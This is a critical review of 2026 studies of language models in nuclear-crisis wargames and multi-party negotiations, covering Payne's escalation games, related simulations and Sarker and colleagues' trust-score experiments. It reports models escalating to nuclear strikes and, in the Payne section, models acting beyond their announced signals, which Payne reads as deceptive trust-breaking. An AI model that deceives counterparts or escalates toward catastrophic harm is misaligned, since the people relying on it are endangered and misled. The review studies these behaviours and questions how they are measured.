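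Payne compares this structure to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in that game both players do better if both cooperate. Here, peace offers no shared benefit to players who want to win, because one side gains territory only when the other loses it, and mutual restraint leaves the balance exactly where mutual escalation would. Escalation destroys forces on both sides, but the victory conditions penalise devastation only if both players choose 1,000 on the same turn.

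The rules also make the first nuclear strike more attractive. Until somebody has acted at 450 or above, the program scores a threat against cities as 350 instead of 850. Against an opponent at 100, such a threat produces a gap of 250 points before anyone has used nuclear weapons and 750 afterwards. Payne intended this rule to stop empty threats from winning territory. The models didn't see these numbers, but they saw the territorial balance and could learn from how it changed.

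No model ever chose any of the eight options below zero. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in. A simpler explanation is that, under the game's scoring, a player who concedes loses territory to any opponent who does not. Testing the models under a rule that rewarded both sides for settling would show whether they are really unwilling to concede.

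### Results with and without a deadline

In nine games, the scenario set no deadline, although the models were told that play would stop after 40 turns. The other twelve had a limit of 12 to 20 turns, and the model holding more territory at the end won. The table gives wins for the first model named, then for the second.

| Pairing | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 | 3–0 | 0–3 |
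| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | 3–0 | 2–1 |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash | 0–1 | 3–2 |

If every game between Claude and GPT-5.2 were a coin toss, two opposite 3–0 results would occur about 3 per cent of the time. This suggests that the reversal was not due to chance, but GPT-5.2 played only four games without a deadline, winning none, and eight with one, winning 75 per cent.

GPT-5.2's actions are better evidence that it changed its play. The next table gives each model's average action and how often it reached each of three levels of escalation. The percentages are out of 14 because Payne counts both sides of each self-play game.

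| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Reached 450 (%) | Reached 850 (%) | Reached 1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. The other two models' averages were nearly the same with and without a deadline. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war (1,000). In the two games where it reached 1,000, it had chosen 950 and 725, and accidents raised those choices to 1,000. Gemini deliberately chose 1,000 once, on the fourth turn of a scenario about a feared first strike.

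At least one side reached 450 in 20 of the 21 games, which is the source of the widely repeated claim that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. That figure counts every action at 450 or above as nuclear use, including the threats at 850 and 950, which involve no strike. Payne notes three occasions on which a player threatened cities before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the true figure could be somewhat lower.

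The two groups of games differed in their stories as well as in whether they had a deadline. The games without a deadline were about an alliance under pressure or a rising power challenging a declining one. Those with a deadline were about a race for minerals, a feared first strike, the survival of a regime and a military standoff. According to the first-strike prompt, success "requires decisive nuclear action", and according to the regime prompt, "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, but argues that each model behaved consistently across the scenarios in each group.

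GPT-5.2 seems to have escalated because the prompt stressed the deadline and spelled out what losing would mean. The appendix mentions earlier games with the first-strike story in which the program did not enforce a deadline, and GPT-5.2 still de-escalated in those. Payne gives no count of these games, but they suggest that the alarming story was not enough by itself to make GPT-5.2 escalate. A known last turn was not enough either. Two of the games without a deadline reached the 40-turn limit, both with GPT-5.2, and it made no late nuclear attack in either. In one of them, Claude announced a forward deployment of nuclear weapons on turn 40 and threatened its opponent's cities.

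### Signals and actions

Payne counts an action as matching its signal if the two are within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Matched (%) | Went further than announced (%) | Held back (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3 | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 24.2 | 25.8 |

Payne credits Claude with a cunning strategy of building trust when stakes were low and breaking it when they were high. Below 200, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. Its actions went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time between 200 and 500, and 60 per cent of the time above 500.

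The 50-point rule exaggerates this contrast because the steps on the ladder are so uneven. A model that announces border incursions (50) and then strikes deep inside the opponent's territory (90) counts as honest. Between 175 and 950, every step is at least 75 points, so a difference of one step counts as deception. Sorting the moves by the level of the action exaggerates the contrast further, since a very high action leaves little room for a signal above it. Claude did sometimes go far beyond its signals, by 675 points when it threatened cities on turn 40. But counting steps instead of points would measure the change in its honesty more fairly.

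Some of the apparent deception may also have been accidental. The percentages in the table correspond to roughly 105 moves that went further than announced, and accidents occurred on 46 turns. Payne does not say whether he excluded the accidents. In his main example of GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation, a surprise attack, the model signalled 725 and chose 725, but an accident raised the recorded move to 1,000.

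### Forecasts of the opponent

Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's action by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponent's aggression by 43 points on average, while Gemini overestimated it by 55. Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out.

These averages don't rank the models fairly as forecasters, because some opponents were harder to predict than others. A forecast that misses by one step is off by about 10 points among conventional actions and by 50 to 150 among nuclear ones. Claude played three games without a deadline against GPT-5.2, which mostly chose actions on the lower part of the ladder. GPT-5.2 also predicted the moves of a copy of itself for 40 turns, and that copy never went above 125.

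Some of the worst forecasts came from relying on the opponent's past restraint. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude led by 3.98 points. It took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve, and expected a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won. Gemini made a similar mistake on turn 19 of the regime game, when it predicted an all-out conventional effort from GPT-5.2 just before the nuclear strikes. Both models gave too little weight to how the approaching end of the game changed GPT-5.2's incentives.

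### Threats, betrayals and accidents

The models issued 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 per cent. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude made 34, and their success rates were nearly the same.

Payne (2026) states in *Shall we play a game?*, a short summary for the university's website, that opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after tactical nuclear use. In the full paper, that figure covers all 268 actions at nuclear level, including mere signalling. The paper's figure for tactical use alone is 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent (4 of 28 turns) in another.

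Payne concludes that threats provoke counter-escalation more often than compliance. His figures don't show this, because opponents de-escalated after 27 per cent of threats, and the other 73 per cent includes both opponents who escalated and opponents who stayed at the same level. He also doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated on turns without a threat. If that rate were 15 per cent, threats would work fairly well, but if it were 40 per cent, they would make de-escalation less likely.

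There is even less evidence about how models respond to betrayal. Opponents noticed when a model was unreliable, and rated Gemini's recent signals "not credible" 21 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for Claude and 9 per cent for GPT-5.2. But *AI Arms and Influence* does not compare a model's actions before and after a betrayal, so it is unclear whether the lasting memory of betrayals affected play.

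The accidents could provide a good test of whether models respond to their opponent's actions rather than to the deadline or the story. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that one was unintended, although the prompt invited it to consider doing so. Because accidents are random, two turns on which a player made the same choice and reported the same risk of miscalculation can differ only in whether an accident followed. If the opponent escalates more after the accidents, it is responding to the action it saw. Payne already has the data for this comparison, though 46 cases would allow only a rough estimate.

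### Retaliation or a race for territory

Two players may escalate together because they are responding to the same deadline, or to prompts that warn both against backing down, rather than retaliating against each other. A player also has to match its opponent to avoid losing territory, so it should escalate if it expects the opponent to, even if it has no interest in retaliation.

GPT-5.2's escalation seems to have depended more on deadlines than on retaliation. In the alliance scenario, its game against itself lasted 40 turns without either side going above 125. Against Claude, it was still at 125 on turn 13, when Claude used a tactical nuclear weapon. It never went above 250 in that scenario, so its opponent's escalation had only a small effect. Its large jumps came in the games with deadlines, often near the end. On the last turn of the mineral race, when it was behind, it chose a nuclear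 strike and explained that "there is no future turn to recover".

Claude sometimes used the scenario to justify its moves. In its game against itself, it wrote "My role as aggressor means I must press my advantage decisively now". On turn 5 of that game, one Claude was behind by 3.95 points. Two turns later it chose 850 to its opponent's 350 and won, a swing of nearly 9 points. Because such large swings are possible, a losing player has a strong reason to escalate, regardless of what the opponent has done.

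In one first-strike game, Claude opened at zero, and Gemini responded by de-escalating. A reciprocator would then have stayed low, but Claude gradually escalated and won. Gemini came closer to retaliation in another game, where it answered a nuclear demonstration with a nuclear threat, but its stated reason was to show that the opponent's brinkmanship would not work. Trying to win under these rules can explain most of the escalation that Payne describes in detail, and only some of it looks like a response to the opponent's last move.

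### Objections and Payne's replies

Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for robust statistics and that newer models may behave differently. He does not discuss how unequal the three models were. GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's latest frontier model, the version of Claude Sonnet 4 was from May 2025, and Gemini 3 Flash was from Google's smaller and cheaper line. The results therefore can't show that one company's models are more warlike than another's, though Payne sees "striking parallels" with the personalities in his earlier tournaments.

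He answers the objection that the Cold War setting primed the models by pointing out that each model played both states and kept its own style on either side. If the setting had dictated their play, all three should have behaved alike. This is a good argument that the model makes a difference, but it does not show why all three escalated so far, because they shared the setting, the scoring and the menu of options.

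The role descriptions influenced at least the models' language. The prompt calls one of the two leaders "unpredictable" and says, in slightly different words, that he decides by "intuition with bravado". Payne presents Gemini as a follower of the "madman theory", the idea that seeming irrational makes threats more effective, and quotes several passages in which the leader calls unpredictability an asset. According to his footnote, one of these came from Claude playing the same leader against itself. Still, Gemini described unpredictability as a strategy on 29 per cent of its turns, Claude on 14 per cent and GPT-5.2 on none, so the role alone doesn't explain the language.

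Payne suspects that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that the threat of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. Even when facing certain defeat, GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets.

### Where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look for the cause in the models' training texts. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Much less writing explains how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. This could plausibly explain a tendency that all models share, but it does not account for GPT-5.2's restraint in the games without deadlines. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between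 models show something about models but very little about how people would act in a crisis.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the structure of the game leads to escalation. They ran a wargame in which AI players controlled two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims, and they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the analysts told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed.

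League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not name the models. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson therefore conclude that the source of escalation is unknown. Their comparison suggests that the goal is a likelier cause than the new weapons, since the weapons alone did not lead to strikes, but it can't show how much a menu contributes.

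The same explanation would fit GPT-5.2's change of behaviour. Payne's prompts without deadlines described the stakes but left the aim fairly open. The mineral race prompt, by contrast, stated that whoever held more territory on turn 15 would win everything, so it added a clear definition of victory along with the deadline.

League and Dawson propose separating the causes with a few hundred runs of one scenario, using one fixed version of one model. Half the runs would offer a menu of moves and half would allow free-form moves. Within each half, the players would either set their own goals or receive them. This would test the effect of the game's structure, but it would not rule out the influence of training texts, because a goal might lead a model to draw on aggressive material it would otherwise not use. League and Dawson saw something like this in their Napoleonic games, where France always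 invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the simulated world.

### Greenland with six states

A much larger simulation varied the description of a crisis while keeping the available actions the same. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. Four were American (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), three were Chinese (Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5.1) and one was European (Mistral Large 3). In each of five rounds, the six players each chose one of eight actions simultaneously. Four of these actions counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive rhetoric and withdrawal from an alliance.

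In the English games, players escalated in 10.7 per cent of moves under the basic description. The rate rose to 28.6 per cent when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, and was 10.9 per cent when it stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. All eight models scored higher under the coercive description on an index that combines escalation with broken commitments and violations of norms. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose the least and Kimi K2.6's the most.

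The effect is too large to dismiss easily, but wording is not its only cause. A player told of possible coercion learns something about another player's intentions and may reasonably prepare to resist. The average over all six roles also doesn't show how much of the effect comes from a more aggressive United States and how much from more defiant responses by the others.

Another problem is that some of the games came from a mock program that stood in for the models. The English sample contains 77,137 moves, which is what all 2,572 English games would produce at 30 moves each, minus the 23 moves that Adl and Williams excluded. The sample must therefore include the 317 games that they classify as mock and the 70 of uncertain origin. These games are probably too few to explain a rise from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent, but Adl and Williams should have removed them.

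Another of their main findings is much less secure. They report that the United States acquired Greenland peacefully in 58 games, mostly through a fixed sequence of offers and appeals by DeepSeek. But 49 of these games were in Danish or Chinese, and the researchers classified no games in either language as real.

Adl and Williams also tried to measure reciprocity by finding the preferences that best explain each model's choices. One weight in their formula is positive if a model tends to benefit players who have just cooperated and harm those who have just escalated. This weight was positive for all eight models. It was 1.1 to 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.7, Mistral Large 3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four. In tests on artificial data, the method got the sizes of its weights badly wrong, so only their signs and order are very useful. Pooling the different descriptions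 may also inflate the estimates, because coercive wording makes all the players escalate more, so escalation will tend to follow escalation even if the players don't react to each other.

### Human players and single answers

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four simulations: tensions in the Arctic, a crisis over Taiwan, diplomacy in the Middle East and a wildfire in the United States. Neither Payne nor Adl and Williams had people play the same game as the models. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus. In each round, every state or organisation chose one economic, one security and one political action from a menu of three to six options.

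In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 per cent (Grok) and 54 per cent (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, this fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Choosing at random from three to six options would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so the models did little or no better than chance in the second round.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models update their strategies differently from people as a crisis develops, but their procedure could also explain the difference. The students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, whereas one model had to choose for every actor in both rounds in a single answer. The model had no opponent and no news to react to, so the study can't measure reciprocity.

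Both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round. The models' shift can't be retaliation against an independent opponent. They may have expected a crisis to get worse, or the second menu may have offered harsher options. The models most often justified their choices on grounds of stability and de-escalation, but the researchers' category for these reasons also includes deterrence and signalling to adversaries, so it can cover quite aggressive moves.

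Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), published on December 3 with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a test in which models responded to scenarios without playing a game. Eight frontier models, which the announcement does not name, gave about 380,000 responses to 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. In the crisis scenarios, some models recommended an escalatory nuclear option about 8 per cent of the time and others about 23 per cent. These rates are far below the share of Payne's games that reached nuclear use, but the two are not comparable because a game offers many opportunities to escalate. A player with a 10 per cent chance of escalating on each of 15 turns will do so at least once in 79 per cent of games.

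The country a model advised affected its choices more than added pressure to strike did. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Sentences that increased the pressure changed the rate by at most about 8 percentage points, and the change was significant for only three of the eight models.

Scale AI also asked each escalation question five times, and on average a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the questions. Payne's models usually played each other only once in a given scenario, and one different answer early in a game can change every turn that follows.

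## Repeated negotiation among five parties, one of whom wants no deal

Payne's models began every crisis with no record of how their opponent had behaved in earlier games. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) has the same five parties negotiate 20 times in a row, each carrying forward a single trust score for each of the others. One of the five secretly wants every negotiation to fail. The experiment tests whether the other four can identify that party, and whether doing so helps them reach deals.

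The game adapts one from *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), in which six parties negotiate five issues raised by a project such as an airport. A reproduction, *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), found technical faults in the original code and unfair comparisons between models. Sarker and colleagues changed the procedure so that every proposal goes to a vote.

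### Private scores and walk-away values

The first game is about permits for kerbside freight depots in Chicago. The parties are a logistics company, the city's transport department, a neighbourhood and digital rights coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board. With five issues and four options for each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible deals. Everyone sees the options, but each party has a private score for each one. These are the logistics company's scores.

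| Issue | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community access | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Workforce | 26 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Where depots open | 10 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Environment and noise | 3 | 0 | 44 | 27 |
| Fees and risk | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The company's best deal is worth 100 points. Its walk-away value, which it receives if no deal passes, is 62. If it accepts option 4 on noise and gets its favourite option on every other issue, it scores 10 + 26 + 10 + 27 + 10 = 83. If it also accepts option 4 on the workforce, it scores 68, which is still better than no deal. But if it gets option 1 on noise and its favourites on the other issues, it scores 59 and should vote no.

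The aviation board is the obstructer. Its walk-away value is above 100, so every deal leaves it worse off than no deal. However, its public statements must fit its cover as a safety body. In the main set of games, only 8 to 10 of the 1,024 deals clear the walk-away values of all four honest parties.

The parties take turns proposing a deal. The other four then vote simultaneously and give public reasons. The game ends when a deal gets four of the five votes, including the proposer's own, or after 15 rounds without a deal. If the party that wants no deal always votes no, the other four must all vote yes for a deal to pass.

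In the main set, two of the honest parties are hard bargainers, whose prompt tells them to reject by default any deal only slightly above their walk-away value. The other two are deal-makers, who settle more readily. A second set has one hard bargainer and three deal-makers, but it also uses different private scores, so a difference between the two sets may not be due to the number of hard bargainers. Each condition has ten runs of 20 games.

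### Deals worse than no deal

Sarker and colleagues first ran the main set without trust scores. The table's last column gives the percentage of agreements in which a party accepted less than its walk-away value.

| Model | Games with an agreement (%) | Agreements accepted below walk-away value (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 47.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 41.5 | 0.0 |
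| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 66.5 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning | 94.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 95.5 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 99.5 | 67.8 |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini reached a deal in 199 of 200 games, but about 135 of those deals included such a mistake. Its honest parties gained only 4.8 points on average over their walk-away values, compared with 17.5 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so a high agreement rate does not necessarily mean good negotiating. Claude Sonnet 5 made the same kind of mistake in two-player bargaining. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports that it tried to accept losing offers even though it had its own valuation of the item.

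Sarker and colleagues excluded the two versions without reasoning from their main results because bad deals inflated those versions' agreement rates. They also excluded DeepSeek V4 Flash and the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 Mini, which already agreed so often that trust scores could hardly raise the rate. The remaining two, the reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, often failed to agree, so the main results may overstate how much trust scores would help other models.

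### Three ways of forming trust

After each game, every party rereads the public record and updates its trust score for each of the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. All scores start at 0.5. The parties do not see transcripts of earlier games, so the scores are their only memory of past conduct.

The first method adapts the beta reputation system, an older technique for estimating reliability from good and bad experiences. The model counts positive events, such as accepting an offer that meets a party's own stated conditions, and negative ones, such as rejecting a deal for reasons that contradict an earlier endorsement. A rejection alone does not count as negative. A program then turns the counts into proportions, so that each game with any evidence adds one unit, and multiplies older evidence by 0.9. Trust is

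(positive evidence + 1) / (positive evidence + negative evidence + 2).

Suppose a party records three positive events and one negative event about another party in the first game. That adds 0.75 units of positive evidence and 0.25 of negative, and trust becomes 1.75/3 ≈ 0.58. In the second game it records only negative events. Positive evidence falls to 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, negative evidence rises to 0.9 × 0.25 + 1 = 1.225, and trust drops to 1.675/3.9 ≈ 0.43.

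In the second method, the model follows a rubric of five measures:

- how often a party cast one of exactly two votes that sank a deal
- how much support its own proposals received
- how often it rejected deals that few others rejected
- how often its own proposals failed by a single vote
- how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities

The model chooses how to weight these measures. In the third method, called free-form, it also chooses its own criteria. Both methods produce a rating between 0 and 1 for each game, and the new trust score is 0.7 times the old score plus 0.3 times the rating. A rating of 0.2 in the first game therefore lowers trust from 0.5 to 0.41.

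### Identifying the obstructer

Sarker and colleagues count a detection when an honest party trusts the obstructer less than it trusts each of the other three. Ranking the parties at random would produce a detection 25 per cent of the time. By the fifth game of the main set, Gemini and Grok detected the obstructer in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments, depending on the method.

Over all 20 games, free-form assessment worked best for Gemini (about 98 per cent) and worst for Grok (75 to 89 per cent). The rubric worked best for Grok (96 to 97 per cent) and worst for Gemini (74 to 77 per cent). The beta system stayed between 89 and 96 per cent for both.

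Under the beta system, the obstructer ranked last in trust mainly because trust in the honest parties rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. Average trust in the obstructer stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the starting value, so detecting it by rank does not require much suspicion.

When the models chose their own criteria, they reported giving 73 to 77 per cent of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise, and at most 3.3 per cent to obstruction. Under such criteria, a party that rejects everything can look consistent. When Grok made free-form assessments and was advised on using trust, its hard bargainers gave the obstructer an average score of 0.56, while its deal-makers gave it 0.31. In their private notes, the hard bargainers often described steady rejection as a sign of reliability. The same organisations always held the same roles, so other differences between them may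 have contributed to the gap.

Models do worse in some other games with hidden opponents. In *SocialGym* (2026), nine of ten models did not reliably beat random guessing in at least one of six such games. *Even More Deception* (2026) reports that players of the party game Werewolf mostly failed to identify those with hidden aims, even when prompted to look for them. The obstructer in the negotiations is probably easier to spot because it has to vote in public, game after game, whereas the revealing actions in Werewolf are private.

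Detection also depended on which model played the obstructer. Sarker and colleagues tested each honest model against both obstructers, using free-form assessment with advice. The table shows how often the games ended in agreement.

| Honest parties | Obstructer | Two hard bargainers (%) | One hard bargainer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.0 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | 45.5 | 46.0 |
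| Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok 4.1 Fast | 53.5 | 68.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.5 | 68.5 |

Honest parties identified a Gemini obstructer in 96.6 to 98.8 per cent of assessments and a Grok obstructer in 89.2 to 96.0 per cent. The difference was significant in three of four comparisons. This is good evidence that the honest parties' responses depended on their counterpart. The honest model and the games were the same, and the prompt did not reveal which model was the obstructer, so the parties must have been reacting to differences in how it behaved. The evidence that Grok also prevented more agreements is weaker, since the differences are at most 6.5 percentage points and most of the agreement rates are uncertain by 7 points or more in either direction.

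### Votes for trusted and distrusted proposers

The parties voted more often for offers from proposers they trusted. They accepted 46 to 58 per cent of offers above their walk-away value when their trust in the proposer was above 0.55, and 19 to 42 per cent when it was below 0.45. The gap ranged from 9.0 to 39.9 percentage points, depending on the model, the assessment method and whether the parties had advice.

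This gap may overstate the effect of trust. In most conditions, at least 69 per cent of the votes on offers from distrusted proposers were on offers from the obstructer, which may have deliberately proposed less attractive deals. A hard bargainer might have rejected many of these even without seeing a trust score. A cleaner test would assign the scores at random and compare votes on equally valuable offers.

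The models' written reasoning suggests that the trust scores did have some influence. Without the scores, the models discussed the proposer's credibility in about 2 per cent of votes, but with them Grok did so in 91 to 99 per cent and Gemini in 20 to 63 per cent. In one game, a party played by Grok rejected a deal worth 77 points, 10 above its walk-away value, and cited the proposer's trust score of 0.29.

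That reason is weaker than it looks, because an accepted deal is final and would have been worth 77 points whoever proposed it. The proposer's past conduct matters only for predicting whether a better deal is likely. Suppose the logistics company can take 68 points now or hold out for 83, but gets 62 if the talks fail. Holding out is better only if the chance of getting 83 is above (68 − 62)/(83 − 62), or about 29 per cent. Trust can help a party estimate this chance. The hard bargainers are also instructed to let only evidence about the other parties persuade them to settle for a barely acceptable deal, so the experiment gives them a reason to rely on trust.

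### Trust scores with and without advice

In every condition with trust scores, the prompt explained what the scores meant, and in half of these conditions it also included advice on how to use them. Voters read that an acceptable deal backed by trusted parties is probably close to the best they can get. Proposers read that an untrustworthy party's vote may already be lost, so they should satisfy all the others. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in agreement.

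| Condition | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47.0 | 36.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Beta system | 53.0 | 45.0 | 45.5 | 35.5 |
| Rubric | 48.5 | 43.0 | 41.0 | 37.0 |
| Free-form | 47.0 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 45.0 |
| Beta system with advice | 50.5 | 46.0 | 50.5 | 68.5 |
| Rubric with advice | 45.0 | 42.5 | 52.0 | 58.0 |
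| Free-form with advice | 47.0 | 52.5 | 53.5 | 68.5 |
| All scores fixed at 0.5, with advice | 41.5 | 31.0 | 36.5 | 49.0 |
| Random scores, with advice | 46.5 | 33.5 | 46.5 | 55.5 |

Trust scores alone did not significantly raise agreement in any condition, but they may have had some effect. In games with one hard bargainer, Gemini's average was 6.5 to 12 points higher with trust scores, and Grok's was up to 10 points lower.

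In all six conditions, Grok agreed more often when it had advice than when it had no trust scores, by 9 to 23 points. Gemini's agreement rate rose by at most 16 points and did not change significantly in games with two hard bargainers.

Because the advice comes close to explaining how to win the game, it might have worked without informative scores. The last two rows show two tests of this. When every score stayed at 0.5, agreement fell by 5 to 5.5 points in three of the four cases and rose by 3.5 in the other. This control is imperfect because no party has a high score, so the advice to settle with trusted parties never applies. Random scores avoid that problem, and they produced no significant changes from the baseline.

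Even so, random scores and advice account for 10 of the 23 points that Grok gained with free-form assessment in games with one hard bargainer. The other 13 points, a significant difference, depended on scores that reflected how the parties had behaved.

### Replaying the same scores

Advice can affect agreement by changing how the parties use their scores and by changing the negotiations from which they form those scores. To separate the two effects, Sarker and colleagues gave the scores that Grok had formed without advice to Grok parties that did have advice. The table shows agreement rates.

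| Hard bargainers and method | No advice | Same scores, with advice | New scores, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, beta system | 45.5 | 49.0 | 50.5 |
| Two, rubric | 41.0 | 49.0 | 52.0 |
| Two, free-form | 46.5 | 50.0 | 53.5 |
| One, beta system | 35.5 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| One, rubric | 37.0 | 65.0 | 58.0 |
| One, free-form | 45.0 | 61.5 | 68.5 |

In games with one hard bargainer, advice raised the agreement rate by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, even though the scores were the same. Under the beta system, 64.5 per cent of games failed without advice, so the 30.5-point gain means that better use of the same scores would have avoided 47 per cent of those failures. Sarker and colleagues call this lost potential the "trust-agreement gap". The replay gives a minimum estimate of the gap, because different advice might work better.

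Forming new scores with advice then changed agreement by between −7 and +7 points, none of them significant changes. With two hard bargainers, the gains from advice on the same scores were only 3.5 to 8 points, also not significant. The test therefore shows a gap for Grok 4.1 Fast in one of the two sets of games. The researchers did not run it with Gemini, whose agreement rate changed by at most 4 points with advice.

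Another test with Grok also suggests that better detection alone does little to increase agreement. Starting all trust scores at 0.1 instead of 0.9 raised detection by 14.1 points, but the agreement rate was 51.5 per cent, compared with 53.5 per cent at the higher starting score.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in two-player negotiations over a car. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 could identify the other side's priorities but did not reliably use them to get a better deal. When only the seller knew the other side's preferences, the buyer gained and the seller lost.

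### One vote short

Many negotiations failed by a single vote. In games with two hard bargainers and trust scores, about 90 per cent of Gemini's failures and up to 48 per cent of Grok's included an offer that every honest party could have accepted but one hard bargainer and the obstructer rejected. The hard bargainer had usually identified the obstructer, but the fact that its own vote was decisive appeared in its reasoning in only 0.8 per cent of these cases.

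Some parties treated the obstructer's expected rejection as enough to defeat the deal. One Gemini party predicted "failure regardless of my vote". But the rules allow one rejection, so if the obstructer rejected the deal, it would still pass unless this party or another also rejected it.

Because a deal needs every honest party's vote, a small change in voting can have a large effect. Grok's hard bargainers rejected 80.9 per cent of the offers above their walk-away value without trust scores, and 72.1 per cent with free-form scores and advice. If two hard bargainers vote independently at these rates, both accept an offer 3.6 per cent of the time without scores and 7.8 per cent of the time with scores and advice. Among offers acceptable to all honest parties, the share that passed rose from 11.2 to 19.1 per cent.

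### Majority rule and vetoes

A simple majority would let the honest parties outvote both the obstructer and one hard bargainer, but it would also let them pass deals at another party's expense. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) compared majority and unanimity rules in three-party games where the same model played every party. One party controlled the final offer, and all three voted on it. If it failed, each received a known payoff, equivalent to a walk-away value.

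GPT-4.1 played 12 games with conflicting interests under each voting rule, each with two versions of the final stage, which gave 24 final offers per rule. Under majority rule, 15 offers passed, and each left one party with less than its fallback. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone. The veto protected the parties from losses but rarely led to a better deal, because in the other 22 cases the compromise that would have benefited all three never came to a vote.

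Ali then investigated why proposers miss such compromises, using Qwen3-Next-80B and the unanimity rule. In one game the payoffs were:

| Plan | Proposer | Party making a request | Third party | Parties better off than with no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (requested) | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| 2 (offered) | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| 3 (no deal) | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| 4 | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |

The second party asked for plan 1. The proposer offered plan 2, the second party vetoed it, and the proposer ended with 41 points instead of the 57 that plan 4 would have given it. Plan 2 would have been a good choice for the proposer under majority rule, since the first and third parties both gain from it, but it could not pass under unanimity if the second party voted in its own interest.

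Ali ran each of 60 games twice, giving the proposer the same payoffs, the same request and the same reminder that an offer needed three votes. In one of the two runs, the proposer also saw how many parties would gain from each plan. It reached a deal that benefited everyone in 31 games with these counts and in 6 without them. In 26 games it succeeded only with the counts, and in one game only without them.

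The counts clearly changed what the model offered, but they may not have changed how it reasoned about the voters. It could have succeeded by choosing any plan marked 3. Picking a plan at random would also have produced an offer that helped everyone in 30 of 60 games on average. The proposer with the counts did no better than that, while the one without them did far worse because it usually chose the plan with the highest payoff for itself.

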